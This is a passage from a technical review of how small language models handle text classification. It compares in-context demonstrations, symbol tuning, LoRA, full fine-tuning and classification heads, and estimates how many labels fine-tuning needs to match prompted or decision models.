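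Changing the scoring method helped more than this training. Channel scoring, which compares the probability of the input under each label, raised the untrained model's score from 37.4 to 46.3. Combining it with MetaICL training raised the score to 50.7, close to the 51.5 that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J reached with channel scoring and no extra training.

Training with channel scoring also helped a smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, raising its score from 41.5 to 46.2 on a different set of 26 tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 43.5 without this training. So although FLAN's training hurt models below 8 billion parameters, other kinds of multi-task training can help them.

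GPT-2 Large also improved on entailment after training on other types of task, rising from 34.0 to 49.0 on eight datasets with ordinary likelihood scoring. Some of the training tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, also required comparing two sentences. One dataset, SICK, appears in the published lists for both training and testing, so the training and test tasks may not have been fully separate.

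Better scores on new tasks don't prove that the model learned from the prompt how inputs map to labels. To test this, Min, Lewis and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, such as "apple" for entailment and "orange" for no entailment. The table gives macro-F1 on the 20 classification tasks with ordinary likelihood scoring, where guessing would score 36.0.

| Extra training | Tested with ordinary labels | Tested with random words |
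|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 30.5 |
| MetaICL with ordinary labels | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| MetaICL with random words | 40.7 | 43.5 |

Training with ordinary labels didn't help at all when the label words lost their meaning. Training with random words as labels raised the score by 13 points, to 7.5 above guessing. The assignment of words to classes changed at every training step, so the model couldn't memorise it. A model with 770 million parameters can evidently learn some new mappings from a prompt, and small models usually fail to do so partly because of how they are trained.

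### Labels without meaning

Wei, Hou and colleagues developed this idea into symbol tuning. They took instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models and trained them further on 22 classification datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with about 30,000 arbitrary words, numbers and character strings. They tested the models on 11 new tasks, with different symbols and four demonstrations per label. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would average 42.4%.

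| What the prompt contains | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and ordinary labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Ordinary labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Instruction and symbols | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Symbols only | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost exactly at chance when the labels were symbols, even with an instruction. Symbol tuning raised its scores on symbol labels by up to 16 points, but lowered them by 6 to 7 points when the labels had their ordinary meanings. The larger models improved in every setting. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the smallest model overfitted, so that the new training overrode some of what it had already learned.

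GPT-2 Large showed a similar trade-off after training on random words, losing about 3 points with ordinary labels. This training could therefore harm a small model that only has to recognise positive and negative reviews. It makes more sense when the labels are a company's own codes.

Symbol tuning also made the models better at following flipped labels, an ability that instruction tuning had weakened. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with flipped labels rose by 26.5 points on average, but all the models still averaged only about chance. The same model also gained 18.2 points, more than the larger ones, on tasks where it has to write the answer instead of choosing a label, such as removing the last item from a list.

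Eight billion parameters is well above the range of small models, so these results don't show how a model with one billion would respond. Yang and colleagues provided closer evidence in 2026, when they used definition exercises to make SmolLM2-1.7B better at classifying with made-up labels, though this again made the model slightly worse at other tasks.

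## Does fine-tuning close the gap, and how many labels does it take?

Fine-tuning on a single task usually turns a small model into a useful classifier, even when the same model fails with examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning raised GaMS-1B-Chat's accuracy on SI-NLI from 0.34 to 0.71. A small model needs between a few dozen and many thousands of labels to match a prompted model, depending on the task and on which model it has to match. On some tasks, matching current large models takes far more labels than matching earlier ones did.

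### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and classification heads

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. For the film reviews, each training step works as follows:

1. Put a labelled review into a prompt that ends in "Sentiment:".
2. Calculate the loss on the answer alone, −log P(y | x), where y is the correct label.
3. Adjust all the weights slightly to make that label more likely.

The model still answers by generating the label, but its prompt no longer needs demonstrations, because the weights now contain the task.

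LoRA trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. Where the original network would turn an internal vector z into Wz, the adapted one computes

(W + BA)z

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million weights. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold only 16,384 weights. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the unchanged weights at lower precision.

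LoRA trains fewer weights than full fine-tuning but can produce more accurate models. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared the two methods on 17 tasks, using 18 models with about 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 62.0% before training, 71.8% after full fine-tuning and 74.5% after LoRA. Both methods trained for 500 steps, so full fine-tuning might do better with a different schedule.

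A classification head removes the need to write an answer at all. The network reads the review and produces a final vector h, and the head gives each label c a score:

score(c) = w_c · h + a_c

The label with the highest score is the prediction, as in in-context probing, but training usually adapts the underlying network as well as the weights w_c and constants a_c. Encoders such as BERT normally classify this way, and developers can attach the same kind of head to a text generator like GaMS. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) points out that an encoder with a head always gives a valid class, while a generator can write text that matches none.

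However, the head has to learn from the training examples which texts belong in class 1, even if that class is named "positive", while a language model has already learned roughly what the word means. Schick and Schütze made use of this in Pattern-Exploiting Training, a method they published in 2020. They turned each task into filling a blank, such as "It was ___" after a review, and trained the model on a few labeled examples to fill it with the right word.

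### Choosing with a head or writing a letter

Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, used LoRA to train Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice tasks. One version learned to write the letter of the right answer. The other used a head, which had to work slightly differently here because the options change with every question. It read the question with one candidate answer at a time and gave each combination a single score z. Training raised the right answer's score relative to the others:

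loss = −log [exp(z_right) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)]

For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this head adds only 1,024 weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Training questions | 0.6B, untrained, letter | 0.6B, trained, letter | 0.6B, trained, head | 1.7B, trained, letter | 1.7B, trained, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39,905 | 25.6 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| WinoGrande | 40,398 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
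| PIQA | 16,113 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| SciQ | 11,679 | 49.2 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 27.6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 79.6 |

Sood and Savelka summarise the head's advantage as 2–3 points at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but that range fits the smaller model better. At 0.6 billion, the head led by 2.2 to 3.1 points on every task except ARC-Challenge. At 1.7 billion, it led on the same four tasks by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and only the leads on HellaSwag and PIQA were statistically significant. At 4 and 8 billion, none of the differences were statistically significant.

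Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Averaged over the five tasks, the smallest model scored 40.7% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after learning to write the answer letter, and 76.8% with a classification head. It had thousands of training questions for most tasks, so these results don't show how well either method would work with a few dozen.

The small gain from the head may also come partly from the change of format. The letter-writing model was given all the options together and had to match its choice to a letter, which small models often do poorly. The model with the head processed each option as ordinary text. Including wrong answers in training mattered much more. When Sood and Savelka trained the smallest model only to make correct endings more likely, it scored 53.0% on HellaSwag.

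A fine-tuned model also needs to be scored using the kind of answer it was trained to give. The 1.7B model with a head scored 90.8% on HellaSwag, but only about 59% when the researchers ignored the head and compared the likelihood of each ending. Scoring every model by likelihood could therefore miss most of the gain from fine-tuning.

### Is 100 labels enough?

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labels a small model needs to match a larger prompted one. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on anything from 10 labels to a full training set. The prompted models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Because results depend on which examples a model gets, they repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the others 20 times.

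Their average break-even point is the number of labels at which the fine-tuned model's mean score passes the prompted model's. They also calculated a stricter point, which allows for variation between runs:

mean(fine-tuned) − SD(fine-tuned) > mean(prompted) + SD(prompted)

The table compares the best fine-tuned encoder with the best prompted model on each dataset. Each cell gives the average break-even point and then the stricter one. "Never" means even the full training set wasn't enough.

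| Dataset | Task | Classes | To beat prompts without demonstrations | To beat prompts with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 2 | 350 → 900 | 9,000 → 20,000 |
| MRPC | Same meaning or not | 2 | 350 → 500 | 375 → 700 |
| CoLA | Grammatical or not | 2 | 350 → 700 | 500 → never |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 2 | 4,250 → 6,000 | 5,000 → never |
| AG News | News topics | 4 | 40 → 60 | 300 → 800 |
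| TREC | Question types | 6 | 30 → 50 | 250 → 600 |
| SNIPS | Requests | 7 | 30 → 40 | 50 → never |
| DBpedia | Topics | 14 | 40 → 40 | 50 → 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that fine-tuning needs about 100 labels on average to match prompting, and that allowing for variation adds 100–200%, which would raise the number to 200–300. But the average combines strong and weak prompted models. Against the best prompted model for each dataset, the median break-even point in the table is 195 labels without demonstrations and about 340 with them.

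Fine-tuning can need many more labels to beat prompting reliably than to beat it on average. On SNIPS, it overtook prompting with demonstrations at 50 labels on average, but even with all 15,000 labels, its lead did not hold after accounting for variation. Much of that variation came from the random choice of demonstrations, so someone who tried only one set could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

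The two-class tasks needed the most labels, though the number of classes may not be the reason. MRPC and BoolQ require a model to compare two texts, and CoLA requires it to judge grammar. SST-2 is simpler, but some of the prompted models may have trained on it. Flan-T5, for instance, was much more competitive on SST-2 and AG News than on TREC and SNIPS.

When a task's labels are familiar, a model's existing knowledge can help more than a small training set. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), calibrated scores for label words gave 92.9% accuracy on SST-2 without changing the network, while full fine-tuning on 64 labels reached 86.1% and LoRA 88.5%. But fine-tuning did better at separating subjective from objective sentences, where both full fine-tuning and LoRA reached 93.6%, compared with 80.7% for the calibrated scores.

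### Training a 360-million-parameter model with demonstrations

Fine-tuning and demonstrations can also work together. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) used QLoRA to train five small instruction-tuned models (360 million to 3 billion parameters) to name the relation between two marked names in a sentence. For example, if a person graduated from a school, the answer is "educatedAt". Each run used up to 200,000 training examples, and the models had to write the label exactly.

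The training prompts contained either no demonstrations or two, and the test prompts usually had the same number. On a mixture of general and literary text, two demonstrations raised SmolLM2-360M's average F1 from 0.553 to 0.750 and Llama 3.2 3B's from 0.799 to 0.826. The gap between the models therefore shrank from about 0.25 to 0.08.

To find out where the gain came from, Christou and Tsoumakas also tested models trained with demonstrations on prompts that had none. The table gives average F1, excluding two set-ups that failed for unrelated reasons, such as the model writing out its reasoning instead of a label.

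| Model size | Trained without, tested without | Trained with two, tested without | Trained with two, tested with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 0.647 | 0.373 | 0.778 |
| 3B | 0.817 | 0.679 | 0.823 |

For the sub-billion models, the overall gain breaks down as

0.778 − 0.647 = (0.373 − 0.647) + (0.778 − 0.373)

or a loss of 0.274 and a gain of 0.405. Training with demonstrations did not make these models better at the task in general. It made them depend on having demonstrations in the prompt, though some of the loss may come simply from testing them with an unfamiliar prompt format.

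The models may have relied on the demonstrations to identify which set of labels to use. Each training run combined several datasets with different names for similar relations. Without demonstrations, one version of Qwen2.5 3B answered with labels from the wrong dataset and scored only 0.28. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that training on a mix of prompts with and without demonstrations might reduce this dependence, but Christou and Tsoumakas did not test this.

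### Four demonstrations against LoRA

Gröger and colleagues compared prompting with LoRA more directly, using the same 18 models and three kinds of behaviour:

- **Traits** are ways of answering, such as in French, in bullet points or as a pirate.
- **Transformations** apply a rule the model can already follow, such as copying the input or returning its last word.
- **Maps** follow an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher or a table that links the first letter of the input to an unrelated word.

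The prompts contained four demonstrations, while LoRA trained on 160 answers. The table shows how much each method raised the scores, which ran from 0 to 1.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations, 18 models | LoRA, 18 models | Demonstrations, Qwen2.5 0.5B | LoRA, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Maps | 0.02 | 0.87 | – | – |

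LoRA had 40 times as many examples, so this comparison isn't a fair test of which method makes better use of a label. But the prompts for maps also included the complete table of 26 entries, and the models still hardly ever used it correctly, so a lack of information doesn't explain that result.

Qwen2.5 0.5B gained nothing from demonstrations of traits, but its size may not be the main reason. The 3B version gained only 0.04 and the 7B version 0.11. The base version of Gemma 2 2B gained 0.52, while its instruction-tuned version gained 0.09. Instruction tuning may make some models less likely to continue a pattern from the prompt. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, refused to talk like a pirate.

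The scoring also favoured LoRA on some traits. For the pirate and the grumpy critic, it measured how many words an answer shared with one the model had written earlier under an explicit instruction. LoRA was trained on answers of this kind, but a model given demonstrations could sound like a pirate and still score low because it used different words.

Gröger and colleagues tested standard tasks, which are more relevant to classification. They used AG News, SST-2 and two multiple-choice tasks, again with four demonstrations. On average, demonstrations raised Qwen2.5 0.5B's accuracy by 8 points and LoRA raised it by 24. For SmolLM2 1.7B, the gains were 17 and 35 points. Llama 3.2 1B lost a point with demonstrations and gained 19 with LoRA.

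Further tests on four models of about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters help explain why some tasks need so few labels. Training a LoRA on eight examples gave 71% of the gain from 80 examples on traits and 66% on transformations. On the lookup table, a LoRA trained on eight of the 26 entries answered 48% of questions about those entries correctly, and none about the other 18. A few labels can direct a model towards something it already knows how to do, but they can't teach it the parts of an arbitrary rule that they don't cover.

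### Have current large models moved the break-even point?

Earlier studies mostly supported fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) compared it with in-context learning in models of equal size, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that both methods generalised about equally well to unfamiliar data, though the results of each varied widely. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, which were given no demonstrations. The encoders did better on all four tests, which covered sentiment in news, opinions in tweets, emotions in German political texts and the positions of political parties.

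The most recent comparisons use decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released one of these, Jev, in September 2026. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested how many labels a trained model needs to beat Jev when Jev is given no demonstrations. They trained an encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B with QLoRA, though the Qwen model is slightly too large to count as small here.

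The last two columns give the range of training label counts within which each model first clearly beat Jev, meaning the 95% interval for the difference was above zero.

| Dataset | Classes | Jev, macro-F1 | DeBERTa with all labels, macro-F1 | Labels needed, DeBERTa | Labels needed, Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | up to 100 |
| FPB (financial news) | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | up to 100 |
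| TREC (question types) | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests) | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (requests) | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | not reached | 500–2,500 |

Pecher and colleagues also tested on TREC, where an encoder needed about 30 labels to overtake the best model prompted without demonstrations. Iqbal and colleagues estimate that DeBERTa-v3-large needs about 765 labels on average to match Jev, roughly 25 times as many. DeBERTa-v3-large is larger than the encoders in the earlier study, which should have reduced the number. However, the two studies used different training methods, and Jev's training data, which isn't public, may include TREC.

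In this comparison, unlike the earlier one, tasks with more classes needed more labeled examples. An encoder with a head needs examples of every class, and a random set of 100 included none for 50 of CLINC150's 150 classes. Jev can use the class names instead. Iqbal and colleagues also made the two request tasks easier by offering only a group of related classes that included the right one. Jev might do worse with all 150 options.

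Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested Jev on a wider range of problems. They took 46 English test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, again without demonstrations. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 test sets: all 8 where that method hadn't trained on the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls to rules that the annotators followed but the label names don't express. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and chose it for 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. Training examples can teach a small model such a rule even if it understands language less well than Jev. The diagnosis is partly subjective, since a language model proposed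 the causes and one of the researchers checked them.

They then tested how much 500 training labels would help in 13 settings where Jev had fallen short. An encoder trained on these labels typically closed 59% of the gap between Jev and the paper's method. Using the same labels to find better questions for Jev closed 72%. Comparing a trained small model with an untrained large one therefore overstates the advantage of being small, because the same labels can also improve the large model.

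In relation extraction, Christou and Tsoumakas's best model under one billion parameters, Qwen2.5 0.5B, averaged an F1 of 0.828 on seven general datasets, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison has the same limitation, because the small model was trained on up to 200,000 labelled examples, while the large ones had none in their prompts. RoBERTa-base, an encoder with 125 million parameters, scored 0.826 after training on each dataset, so the advantage came from the training rather than from generating the label.

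### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning takes more labels than the training count suggests. Šuppa and Kopčan trained on 500 labels, but they used another 376 to 1,000 to choose between versions of a model. A model trained on 500 labels can also score lower than a different model given none. On a task about the order of events in news stories, their encoder averaged 30.8, well below Jev's 54.4 without any labels.

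A fine-tuned encoder also can't predict a relation that wasn't in its training labels, so adding one means training it again. A text generator can cover several tasks at once, but it may confuse them. Christou and Tsoumakas's models scored 2 to 3 points lower on average when trained on both general and literary text than when trained on only one. One model generated the label "Org:OrgLocation", which combines pieces of labels from different datasets.

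Fine-tuned classifiers can do poorly on text from a new source, even when the task stays the same. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that the best systems without task-specific training came close, on average, to encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset and clearly beat encoders fine-tuned on a different emotion dataset. Fine-tuning may therefore be worse than prompting when the only available labels come from another kind of text.

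According to *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned encoders cost 10 to 100 times less to run than prompted large models and respond faster by a similar factor. But large models have become cheap enough that the cost difference doesn't always matter. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per 1,000 texts, or $50 per million. At that price, collecting labels for fine-tuning could easily cost more than running the classifier.
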